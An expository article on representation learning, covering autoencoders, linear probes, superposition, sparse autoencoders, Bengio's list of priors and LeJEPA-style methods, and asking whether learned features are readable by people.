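# Representation learning, and whether learned representations serve both machines and human understanding

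## What representation learning is

Representation learning is the part of machine learning in which a system learns its own description of the data instead of receiving one from an engineer. The system turns raw input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a sentence, into a list of numbers. A later program uses that list to answer a question, such as which animal is in the photograph or which word comes next. The usual definition comes from the review *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012; journal version 2013), which describes the aim as finding a form for the data from which a classifier or another predictor can more easily get the information it needs.

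The encoder is the learned function that turns the input into a list of numbers, and that list is the representation. A feature is one measurable property encoded in the list, sometimes by a single number and sometimes by a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many numbers. The predictor uses the representation to perform the downstream task. A neural network is a stack of layers that each compute weighted sums and then apply a simple nonlinear function to the results. Every layer's output is a representation, and its encoder consists of that layer and all the layers before it.

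For decades engineers designed features by hand. Someone building a spam filter might count exclamation marks and check whether the sender is in the address book. Bengio and colleagues grant that this draws on human ingenuity and prior knowledge, but say it takes a lot of labour and slows down every new application. By the time they wrote, learned features had begun to outperform hand-designed ones. Microsoft's deep-network speech system cut the word error rate on one benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5%, and a 2012 network lowered the best error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 26.1% to 15.3%. But people may not know what a learned feature stands for, because training selects it for lowering the error, whereas an engineer chooses a hand-designed feature for a reason they can state.

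Calling a property a "feature" does not imply that people can understand it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered reserving the word for properties that people understand. They pointed out that if AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, discovered an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first, but it would be odd to deny that it was a feature.

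Disciplines mean different things by "representation." *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts the meanings into three levels. In the loosest sense, which is common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense also requires that the information matter to some goal and be in a format that a later stage could use. The retina's output doesn't meet this standard, because it contains the identity of the object in view but not in a form that a simple readout can extract. The strictest sense, used in philosophy and parts of neuroscience, requires that the state influence what the system does, which researchers usually check by altering the state and watching what changes. From here on, "representation"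 has the loose sense and means the list of numbers that an encoder produces, whether or not anything uses it. Showing that a representation is usable, or used, requires further evidence.

### Four training signals

A classifier's obvious target is to make few mistakes, but an encoder has no obvious target because the tasks its representation will serve may not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues name this lack of a clear objective as one of the things that set representation learning apart. They think a good representation disentangles the underlying causes of the data, but they leave open how to turn that into a training criterion. In practice, researchers train on substitute objectives, four of which are common.

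The most direct way to learn a representation uses photographs that people have labelled by class. An encoder turns each photograph into a representation, and a last layer turns that representation into a probability for each class. The error is measured by a number called the loss, which is large when the correct class receives a low probability. Training adjusts every weight in the encoder and the last layer slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Afterwards, one can discard the last layer and reuse the encoder. Labels cost money, and they also let the encoder discard anything they don't depend on, such as the colour of the sofa when the network only has to tell dogs from cats.

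An autoencoder learns a representation without labels by reconstructing its input. An encoder f maps the input x to a representation f(x), a second network g (the decoder) reconstructs x from f(x), and the loss is the squared difference ‖x − g(f(x))‖². If the representation could hold all the information in the input, the two networks could just copy it, so designers give the representation fewer dimensions than the input or allow only a few nonzero entries. When f and g are both linear, the autoencoder learns essentially what principal component analysis does, a statistical method that finds the directions along which the data vary most. Bengio and colleagues point out that a chain of linear steps is equivalent to one linear step, so extra layers add nothing unless there is a nonlinear function between them.

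A third training signal is agreement between two views of the same input. The views may be two crops of a photograph, or a photograph and its caption, with a separate encoder for the text. Training pulls the representations of the two views together and, in the most common version, pushes each away from the representations of unrelated inputs. Without that push or some other safeguard, the encoder could achieve perfect agreement by mapping every input to the same point. The encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between the views, so shifting the colours of one crop tends to remove colour from the representation.

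The last signal comes from predicting a missing or next part of the data. For text, the network encodes the opening words of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The more probability it gave to the actual next word, the lower its loss. In a variant, the network predicts words removed from the middle of a sentence or patches removed from an image. The answers are already in the data, so almost any text can serve as training material. Predicting words can also require knowledge of other subjects, such as some geography to complete "The capital of Peru is", so the features learned this way often help with other tasks.

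Foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many downstream tasks, learn mostly through this kind of prediction. Large language models form their representations mainly by predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers then tune them on worked examples and on scores for their answers, which are labels in a loose sense. Many image encoders learn from agreement instead, including OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Reconstruction has a smaller role. It is used to train sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for inspecting other networks, and the compressors inside many image generators.

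Designers can add priors to any of these signals, which are assumptions about the world built in before training. But none of the four losses includes a term for whether a person could understand the result.

### A worked example: exclusive-or

A toy problem shows how much the ease of predicting from a representation can differ from the ease of reading it. The problem has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

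No weighted sum of x1 and x2 gives this answer. Suppose a·x1 + b·x2 + c did. Then c must be 0 to get (0, 0) right, and a and b must both be 1 to get (1, 0) and (0, 1) right. But then the sum for (1, 1) is 2, when it should be 0. Requiring only that the sum fall on the correct side of a cut-off doesn't help either. The sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so if the latter two are both above the cut-off, at least one of the former must be too.

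If an encoder adds the feature h = x1·x2, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, exclusive-or becomes a weighted sum of the features, x1 + x2 − 2h. People can also easily interpret the three features as "the first input is on", "the second input is on" and "both inputs are on".

A different encoder might deliver the same material in mixed form, as u = x1 + h, v = x2 − h and w = x1 + x2 + h. The answer is then 3u + 3v − 2w, and it is correct on all four inputs:

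| x1 | x2 | h | x1 + x2 − 2h | u | v | w | 3u + 3v − 2w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 + 0 − 6 = 0 |

The mixed version works just as well for the machine, because the predictor is still one weighted sum and no information is lost, since x1 = 2u + v − w, x2 = w − u and h = w − u − v. But it is harder for a person to understand. A careful reader may notice that v is 1 only when the second input is on and the first is off, but u takes the values 0, 0, 1, 2 and w takes the values 0, 1, 1, 3, and neither has an everyday name. A person can still undo the mixing by hand when there are only three numbers, but the representations inside a language model have thousands, and nobody has the formulas for unmixing them.

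The point holds well beyond exclusive-or. Elhage and colleagues imagine applying a random invertible linear transformation M to a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers, and building the inverse of M into the weights that come next. The model behaves identically, though every coordinate now means something else. Coordinates do matter if a layer applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The mixing then no longer cancels out, and training may favour features that line up with single numbers, which in that setting are called neurons. But this alignment isn't guaranteed, and many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things.

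So we can't tell from a low prediction error whether people can understand the features. We need to ask three separate questions about a feature. Does it help a predictor? Is it interpretable, meaning that people can tell what it stands for well enough to predict where it will be active? Is it useful for human reasoning, meaning that people solve problems, make decisions or form hypotheses better with it than without it? The feature h helps the predictor and has a clear meaning, but only an experiment with people could show whether it would help anyone think about exclusive-or.

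### Linear probes

The standard tool for answering the question about predictors is the linear probe. A researcher freezes a trained network, runs labelled inputs through it, records the numbers that represent each input at one layer, and fits a simple predictor that estimates the label from a weighted sum of those numbers alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, because they measure each layer without affecting the model.

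What they measure is format. No layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it, and yet probes on later layers usually do better. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion on the savannah, shown once as a photograph and once as a dump of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person run in time. (It would be the other way round for a program that reads files, so "easy to use" always needs a user.)

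Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, misclassified 94% of ImageNet validation images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and the error fell almost continuously in between. Some of that fall may be because later probes had more inputs. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel of a layer over the whole image, which left 256 inputs for the probe after the first block and 2,048 for the one after the last. But the number of inputs cannot explain all of the fall, because the error also dropped from 77% to 51% over six blocks where that number stayed at 1,024.

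In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that a probe can succeed on a property that the trained network never uses, and that only an intervention can show use. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, the layers reduced probe error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the weights were still random. The survey also covers an experiment on neurons that detect French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

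A poor score is also ambiguous, because the representation may lack the property or may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

### Superposition

One such form is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in a single number. The features a and b are each 0 or 1, and the network stores only s = a − b. The readout for a is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise, and the readout for b applies the same rule to −s. Both readouts are correct unless a and b are both 1, because then s = 0, the same as when both are 0.

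If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, that collision happens on one input in 400. The clipped readout then explains about 95% of the variance in each feature, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains only 50% of the variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe would therefore get a mediocre score on a feature that one extra nonlinear step recovers almost perfectly.

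Three features fit into two numbers in much the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. When one feature is active with strength t, measuring along its direction gives t. Measuring along either of the others gives −t/2, which clipping sets to zero. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and both numbers are zero, so no readout can distinguish this from the case where no feature is active.

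Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, as a pentagon. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the dimension. Features stored this way overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other if each is rarely active.

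This may explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. If features outnumber neurons, some features have to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much carries over from toy networks to real ones. Neurons can also respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perfectly separate features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The mixed features u, v and w from the exclusive-or example are also uncrowded, with three features in three numbers. Researchers can't tell whether features are crowded by looking at single neurons.

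### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to pull overlapping features apart. It trains on reconstruction, but where an ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input, an SAE spreads it over a much longer list in which only a few entries may be nonzero. Each entry has a direction of its own, and together these directions form a learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, use a version with three steps. Here x is the representation under study:

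1. Encode. Subtract a learned offset b from x and multiply by a learned matrix, which yields one score per dictionary entry: W_enc(x − b).
2. Keep the K largest scores and set all the others to zero. Call the result z.
3. Reconstruct. Add up the directions of the surviving entries, each weighted by its score, and put the offset back: x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Training lowers ‖x − x̂‖² over many inputs, without using labels. People or programs name each entry afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

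Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions of the turbine arrangement, the offset is zero, and x is the first direction at strength 2. Scoring x against each direction gives 2, −1 and −1. With K = 1, the encoder keeps only the 2, and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two features are instead both active at strength 1, the scores are ½, ½ and −1, and even with K = 2 the reconstruction has only half the correct strength. A trained encoder can score with weights that differ from the dictionary's directions, which may reduce this error, but the example shows why the method relies on few features being active at once.

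Earlier SAEs controlled sparsity by penalizing large scores, which also shrank the scores of entries that should have been active. Keeping only the K largest scores avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues also found that up to 90% of the entries in a large dictionary could stop activating altogether during training. To reduce this, they gave the encoder a better starting point and added a loss term that trains these entries to reconstruct the remaining error. In the 16-million-entry SAE they trained on GPT-4's representations, only 7% of entries had stopped activating.

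Estimates of how much of the original representation such a dictionary captures depend heavily on the measure used. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own representation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE scored 98.2% on a scale where zero means wiping out the representation completely, which is a very low baseline. But the patched model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute, so the reconstruction leaves out a good deal that GPT-4 relies on.

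Even good reconstruction would not prove that the entries mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by keeping a separate entry for every possible input, but would be uninteresting. Shi and colleagues call the entries "latents" rather than features, because whether they match the network's own features is disputed. Researchers choose the dictionary's length, so an SAE with 30 million entries is no evidence of 30 million features.

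### The hope that representations would serve people too

Baker and colleagues count outsiders, including scientists, as possible users of a system's representations. Two essays explain an older hope that people might think with these representations.

In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah (2015) proposed learned representations as a new tool for extending what people can think. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that there may be thoughts human brains cannot think, just as there are odours only dogs can smell. The interface designer Bret Victor replied in a talk, Olah's starting point, that people build tools to bring such things within reach, as microscopes do for cells. Olah's main example was a map of Wikipedia. A network learned a representation of each article by predicting its words, and a second algorithm placed a sample of the articles on a flat page, keeping those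 with similar representations close together. Sport, music, films, species and science formed large clusters. The size of the sports cluster surprised Olah, who then reflected that athletes, teams, seasons and stadiums often have their own articles.

In the essay, Olah wrote that he had no idea how one would optimise a representation for the human brain, or what that would even mean, and that he was not sure the map was "terribly useful". The map also does not address whether the learned features are readable. It shows which articles lie close together after a drastic flattening to two dimensions, and its axes have no meaning.

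Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, move from looking at representations to manipulating them. They contrast two uses of computers. In one, people outsource a problem and the machine returns an answer. In the other, the computer changes the operations people think with, as Descartes's method of putting geometry into algebra did. They demonstrate the second use with a tool for designing fonts. A network trained on more than 50,000 fonts describes each 64 × 64 pixel letter with 40 numbers instead of 4,096. The user drags some bold fonts into one box and some ordinary ones into another. The tool averages the 40 numbers within each box and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. Adding a little of that difference to any font makes it bolder. This works better than crude thickening because it also moves the bar of the "A" down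 to preserve the enclosed white space. Professional designers do the same, but nobody had programmed the tool to do it.

The user supplied the idea of boldness by choosing the examples, and none of the 40 numbers had to mean anything by itself. The rule about white space stayed implicit in the network, and Carter and Nielsen say it would be better if the interface could make such principles explicit. They also report failures, such as many generated fonts lacking the tail on the capital "Q". In some models of faces, adding a "smile" direction also made the face look more feminine, because the women in the training pictures were smiling more often than the men.

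Victor (2017) read a draft and was not persuaded, writing to the two in November 2017 that the notes in the letter might sound oppositional "because, well, I'm opposed". One note questioned the draft's historical claim that research on artificial intelligence and research on augmenting human intelligence had competed for funding and talent. Victor could not think offhand of a case of competition for either, but the claim stayed in the published essay.

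Carter and Nielsen demonstrate the tools but do not compare people working with and without them. They thought the important test in the long run would be whether artists used such tools to develop new styles, and whether scientists used them to reach understanding they could not have reached otherwise.

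## The assumptions a good representation is said to encode

Carter and Nielsen hope that scientists can learn from such tools, but this depends on learned features corresponding to something in the world. A low loss doesn't guarantee that correspondence, because very different encoders can achieve the same loss. Which encoder training produces depends partly on the learner's priors, its built-in assumptions about the world. Bengio and colleagues list ten priors that they expect to help with many tasks, because these priors describe the world in general rather than one problem. They think many of them help a learner find and disentangle the factors of variation, the underlying causes of differences between inputs.

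| Prior | Claim | Everyday example | One way to build it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Similar inputs usually call for similar outputs | A slightly darker photograph of a cat still shows a cat | Weight decay, a penalty on large weights |
| Multiple explanatory factors | Several causes combine to produce the data, and what holds for one mostly holds whatever the others are | Someone who has seen glasses on a few faces recognises them on a new one | Features that can vary independently of each other |
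| Hierarchy | Simpler concepts define more abstract ones | A street has houses, and houses have doors and windows | Several layers, each computed from the one before |
| Semi-supervised learning | The factors that explain the inputs also explain much of what people want to predict | A child who has watched many birds needs to hear the word "heron" only once or twice | Training an encoder on unlabelled data, then a predictor on a few labelled examples |
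| Shared factors across tasks | Different tasks depend on overlapping sets of factors | The ripeness of a pear matters for when to eat it and for how to pack it | One encoder that feeds several predictors |
| Manifolds | Real data lie close to a region with far fewer dimensions than the input | Random pixels almost never look like a photograph | An autoencoder with a short representation |
| Natural clustering | Different categories occupy separate regions, with few cases in between | There are many cats and many dogs, but hardly any animals halfway between | A classifier trained to ignore small movements within a region |
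| Temporal and spatial coherence | Neighbouring moments or places mostly show the same things | The person speaking in one frame of a film is usually still there in the next | A penalty on changes in the representation between consecutive frames |
| Sparsity | Only a few of the possible factors matter for any one input | A photograph of a kitchen rarely needs a feature for sails | A penalty on nonzero features, or a limit on their number, as in a sparse autoencoder |
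| Simple dependencies | Good high-level factors relate to each other in simple, usually linear ways | A taxi fare rises by the same amount with every kilometre | A linear predictor on top of the representation |

A year later, *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) repeated the list with small changes. Coherence now meant that neighbouring observations are easy to predict from each other, with slow change as a special case. Under the semi-supervised prior, Bengio now warned that the factors behind most of the variation in the inputs may obscure the ones that matter for the task. In photographs of skin, for instance, lighting may change far more pixels than the difference between a harmless mole and a dangerous one. Bengio also wrote that it is not obvious what an "underlying factor" is, but that one possibility is something that can be changed without changing the rest.

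### Why smoothness is not enough

A learner that assumes only smoothness answers a new question by averaging the answers from similar past examples. This works if the answer has few ups and downs across the space of inputs. Bengio and colleagues object that the number of ups and downs may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors, and that such a learner needs examples of each one. This is a form of the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data needed to cover a space as its dimensions increase. If we divide each dimension into ten steps, two dimensions give 100 cells to cover and ten dimensions give ten billion.

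Exclusive-or, extended to many inputs, is the worst case for the assumption that similar inputs have similar answers. The answer is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Changing any single input flips the answer, so the nearest neighbours of every case have the opposite answer. With 20 inputs, this is true of all 1,048,576 cases. A learner that copies the answer of the most similar stored example will get a new case wrong whenever it has stored one of those neighbours.

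Now suppose that an encoder supplies one feature, the number of inputs that are on. This feature has only 21 possible values, so the same copying method needs only 21 examples. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep the smoothness assumption but apply it after encoding. They want an encoder to learn features in which similar inputs have similar answers, and are willing to put a smoothness-based predictor on top.

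Real problems are rarely this hard, and a large number of raw inputs doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A photograph with a million pixels can be easy to classify if the photographs that actually occur vary in only a few ways. The assumption that data vary in this limited way is called the manifold prior, and it is one reason to assume more than smoothness.

### The counting argument

Assuming several factors also lets a learner distinguish many more cases with the same number of parameters. Ten on-or-off features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A clustering method, which assigns each input to the nearest of several centres, needs 1,024 centres to distinguish as many cases. For pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, those centres require 1,024 × 784 = 802,816 parameters, while ten features that each compare a weighted sum of the pixels with a cut-off require 10 × 785 = 7,850.

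Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that clustering, nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees need roughly N parameters or examples to distinguish N regions of the input space. A distributed representation, whose features can vary independently, can distinguish up to 2ᴺ regions with roughly N parameters, or 2ᵏ if only k features are active at a time. It needs fewer parameters because it can reuse each feature in many regions. A feature for glasses learned from bearded faces also works on clean-shaven ones, whereas a separate cluster for bearded faces with glasses does not.

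But 1,024 is an upper limit. If the input has only two numbers, the ten cut-offs are lines on a plane, which divide it into at most 56 regions. A linear predictor on ten features also has only eleven adjustable numbers, so it can't give 1,024 unrelated answers. This advantage holds only if the world's factors combine freely and the answers depend on them in a simple way. Both conditions are among the priors.

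Hierarchy makes a representation more efficient by letting later layers reuse features from earlier ones. A feature for wheels can be reused in later features for cars, prams and bicycles, and the number of paths for such reuse can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Bengio and colleagues cite proofs that for some families of functions a deep representation is exponentially more efficient than one with too few layers.

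These counts don't measure how readable the features are. The mixed features u, v and w from the exclusive-or example distinguish the four cases just as well as the readable ones do. If anything, single features in a distributed representation are harder to read than clusters. A person can look at the members of a cluster, but in Bengio and colleagues' definition of a distributed representation, several active features together represent a concept, and each feature helps represent many concepts.

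### Natural clustering and the categories people name

Natural clustering is the prior most directly connected to human concepts. Bengio and colleagues assume that each category, such as a kind of object, has its own region where the data are dense. Small realistic changes, such as a cat turning its head, keep an example within its region and preserve its category. A straight line from an example of one category to an example of another generally passes through inputs that rarely occur.

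A straight line between two pictures in raw pixel space is a weak test of whether they belong to the same category. Averaging two photographs gives a double exposure whether they show a cat and a dog or two cats in different poses. A series of realistic pictures can lead from one cat pose to the other, but hardly any such series leads from a cat to a dog. To use the prior, a learner has to follow the curved region where the realistic pictures lie.

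Bengio and colleagues describe a method that does this, the Manifold Tangent Classifier. It first trains an autoencoder with a loss that penalizes the representation for reacting to any small change in the input. The decoder still has to tell the training examples apart to reconstruct them, so the representation stays sensitive mainly to the ways real examples vary. For each example, the method then computes the few directions of change to which the representation is most sensitive. For handwritten digits, these looked like small shifts and rotations, and for documents, like replacing a word with another on the same theme. The method then trains a classifier to give the same answer along those directions. The classifier misread 0.81% of the test digits, which was a record at the time for methods without built-in knowledge of images.

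This assumption helps a machine, and Bengio and colleagues add that it also fits the idea that "humans have named categories and classes because of such statistical structure", which brains discover and culture passes on. If that is right, a network that finds the clusters in its data will also find many of the categories people have words for. People could then name its features easily, even though nobody had trained it for that.

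The remark is one sentence long and comes without evidence, but it has testable consequences. If it is right, networks trained without labels should group photographs roughly as people do. People who live among the same animals and plants should classify them similarly, even if their languages are unrelated. People should disagree most where the data have no gaps, as in the colours between green and blue.

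Statistical structure can't be the whole explanation, because people also draw lines where there is no gap. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may look almost identical, but people separate them because of what happens to those who eat them. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so no collection of plant photographs would yield a cluster of weeds. Other categories come from law and custom. In many countries a person becomes an adult on their eighteenth birthday, although nothing observable about them changes overnight. Clusters also exist at many levels, from Siamese cats to mammals, and the prior doesn't explain why some levels get an everyday word and others don't.

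People may also need culture to acquire some concepts in the first place, whereas in the remark about clustering, culture only spreads them. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) proposes that a brain learning alone would have great difficulty reaching high-level concepts, because its learning would get stuck in states that no small adjustment can improve. In this theory, hints from other people guide the brain past these states, and language lets a population recombine ideas and search quickly for better ones.

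This makes evidence from current models harder to interpret. A network that learns from captions or text receives the same hints as a child, because people have already sorted the world into words. If its features match human categories, the match may come from the words rather than from gaps in the data. Networks trained on images alone give a cleaner test, though people still chose what to photograph and how to frame it.

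### Which priors favour readable features

Rotating a representation is a simple way to check whether a prior favours readable features or only makes prediction easier. Like the mixing in the exclusive-or example, rotation makes the features harder to read but no harder for a linear predictor to use. It also preserves all distances between representations. A prior that fits the rotated representation as well as the original does not favour the readable one.

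Rotating a representation preserves smoothness because nearby representations stay nearby. It also preserves the manifold prior because a curved surface keeps the same number of dimensions when rotated. The semi-supervised prior, shared factors and simple dependencies concern what a predictor can extract or whether relations are linear, and rotation changes neither. Rotation preserves hierarchy too, as long as the next layer's weights compensate for it. All six priors can help a predictor without making any single feature easier to interpret.

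Rotating a representation usually destroys its sparsity. If one feature out of a hundred is active, a typical rotation makes all hundred nonzero, so a preference for zeros is also a preference for particular directions. Assuming only that several explanatory factors exist allows features to mix them in any way, but the stronger assumption that each factor has its own feature rules out such mixing.

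Temporal coherence also has two versions. One penalizes the total change in the features from one video frame to the next. Rotating the features doesn't change that total, so the penalty has no effect on readability. The other version would sort features by how fast they change, since different factors change at different speeds, as Bengio and colleagues point out. In a film, the position of a speaker's lips changes much faster than the speaker's identity. Sorting by speed would separate these two factors, which a rotation would mix.

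Rotating a representation preserves its natural clusters, which still help people understand it. Someone can name a cluster by looking at its members, without knowing what any of the coordinates mean, as Olah did with the map of Wikipedia articles.

Sparsity and separate factors can pick out particular directions in a representation, but people can name those directions only if they already have, or can form, a concept of what each one tracks. Theorists have also proved that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the true factors, so the factors a model learns depend heavily on which further assumptions the designer chooses.

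### From a list to training methods

In *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) used the list to organise a large family of methods. They called its items "meta-priors" and argued that essentially every method they reviewed relied on at least one. Their table has four headings: disentanglement, hierarchy, semi-supervised learning and clustering. It has no heading for sparsity. Disentanglement was the most popular, with twelve methods, followed by hierarchy with seven and the others with a few each. They thought that nearly all the methods enforce manifold structure, and that most practical designs include smoothness and coherence.

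Most of the methods modify the variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over possible representations instead of a single point. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on how far this distribution departs from one the designer has chosen, usually a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one in which the representation's numbers are independent.

Tschannen and colleagues identify three places where a designer can build in a meta-prior. The first is the penalty, which the β-VAE, for example, multiplies by a factor greater than one to encourage independent features. The second is the structure of the encoder and decoder, which designers can divide into levels to obtain a hierarchy. The third is the prior, where designers can replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several to favour clusters.

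In their review, Tschannen and colleagues thought it unclear how disentanglement should be defined and how well the methods achieve it without labels. They concluded that explicit or implicit supervision remained a key enabler. They also described a trade-off in which a representation's usefulness for a task depends on how much its designers knew about that task beforehand.

### LeJEPA and the evenly spread representation

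In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) proposed that when designers know nothing about the task, the whole set of representations should form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Their method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which trains an encoder so that the representation of one view of an input predicts the representation of another. Earlier JEPAs relied on a collection of training tricks to keep the encoder from mapping every input to the same point, and Balestriero and LeCun replaced these tricks with the Gaussian target.

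An even spread of variance might help when a researcher fits a linear probe to noisy labels. For example, a representation might consist of two uncorrelated numbers with a total variance of 2. The uncertainty of each fitted weight is proportional to one divided by the variance of its number. If both numbers have variance 1, the total uncertainty is proportional to 1/1 + 1/1 = 2. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, it is proportional to 1/1.9 + 1/0.1 ≈ 10.5.

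Probes often include a penalty that shrinks their weights. With a penalty of 0.1 on this scale, each weight shrinks to a fraction v/(v + 0.1) of its true size, where v is the variance of the number it multiplies. In the even version, both weights keep 91% of their size. In the uneven version, the weight on the strong number keeps 95%, but the weight on the weak number keeps only 50%, which hurts any task that depends on the weak number. Balestriero and LeCun prove that whenever the variances differ, the uneven version gives a more biased probe for some task. For predictors that average over nearby examples, they show under further conditions that the Gaussian is the best of all distributions with the same total variance.

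In the same example, however, a task that depends only on the strong number does slightly better with the uneven version, 95% against 91%, because the proof concerns only the worst possible task. Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from an uneven representation. The ten priors were an attempt to describe such structure, while LeJEPA's target follows from assuming no knowledge of the task.

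To enforce the target, LeJEPA projects the representations of a batch of images onto random directions and compares the values along each direction with a standard bell curve. If the values matched in every direction, the representations as a whole would be Gaussian. A large encoder trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, so the approach works for prediction. But the target has the same shape in every direction, so it does not favour readable features, and a feature for size fits it no better than a mixture of size and colour does.

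### Adding structure back

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) explicitly assume that the world's factors are independent, that their statistics stay the same from one view to the next, and that each factor changes between views by a predictable part plus independent noise. If the factors are also Gaussian and all follow the same linear rule of change, an optimal LeJEPA encoder recovers them up to a rotation.

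This is because transforming a factor nonlinearly reduces the correlation between views. If a factor has a correlation of 0.9 between two views, a linear function of it also has a correlation of 0.9, but its square has a correlation of 0.81. Klindt and colleagues also prove that within this class of worlds the guarantee holds only for Gaussian factors. A linear probe can recover every factor from such a representation, although each number in the representation may still mix all of them.

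Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, illustrate the problem with mixing using the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one feature combines the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. They add the assumption that no two factors affect exactly the same set of measurements. Suppose one factor affects measurements 1 to 3 and another affects measurements 3 to 5, for a total of six links. A rotation that mixes the two factors produces two features that each affect all five measurements, for a total of ten links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. If a further condition rules out exact cancellations, this recovers every factor separately, apart from order and sign. This new form of the sparsity prior applies to the number of measurements each factor affects, not the number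 of factors active at once.

In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) use sparsity in its original form. They point out that a Gaussian target favours dense representations, in which nearly every number is nonzero for every input. Their target is a bell curve that the designer can shift before negative values are set to zero. With no shift, half the entries are zero, and with a downward shift of one standard deviation about 84% are. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, accuracy dropped sharply only when more than about 95% of the entries were zero, so a predictor can work without most of the active features. Kuang and colleagues cite older work for the view that sparse, non-negative features are easier to interpret, but they report benefits only in sparsity, statistical independence and classification.

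Sparsity can conflict with temporal coherence. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found this conflict in the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to interpret language models. The standard training loss treats each token (a word or word fragment) as independent of the ones before it, and assumes that about the same number of concepts are active at every position. Language models' representations fit neither assumption. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's representation, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the representations rose steadily through a text.

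When a sparse autoencoder allows too few active entries, it may describe two very similar representations with different sets of entries, which makes it harder for people to say what an entry stands for. Lubana and colleagues add a prior to help people read the representations. They predict as much of each representation as they can from the context and require sparsity only of the rest. The predictable part followed slowly changing information, such as which event in a story was under way.

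### Whether trained networks satisfy the assumptions

Arguments like these can make an assumption plausible and show what would follow if it held, but they can't show that a trained network satisfies it. LeJEPA's target, an isotropic Gaussian, is precise enough to check. Das and Chaudhari trained encoders with 64-number representations on a collection of small photographs and measured the effective number of directions over which the variance was spread. For an isotropic Gaussian, the number would be 64. For LeJEPA, it was 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200.

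Part of the reason is that LeJEPA's check for whether representations follow a Gaussian distribution is weak. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 representations that occupied only 48 of the 64 dimensions, yet they scored closer to the target than actual Gaussian samples did. Larger batches helped, but more projections did not.

The other part is a conflict within the loss. When crops of an image look different from each other, the encoder can reduce the differences between their representations by making them all shorter. Ambiguous images, such as photographs of partly hidden ferrets, therefore end up with shorter representations than clear ones. Ambiguous images also tend to lie in particular directions, between two classes, so length depends on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

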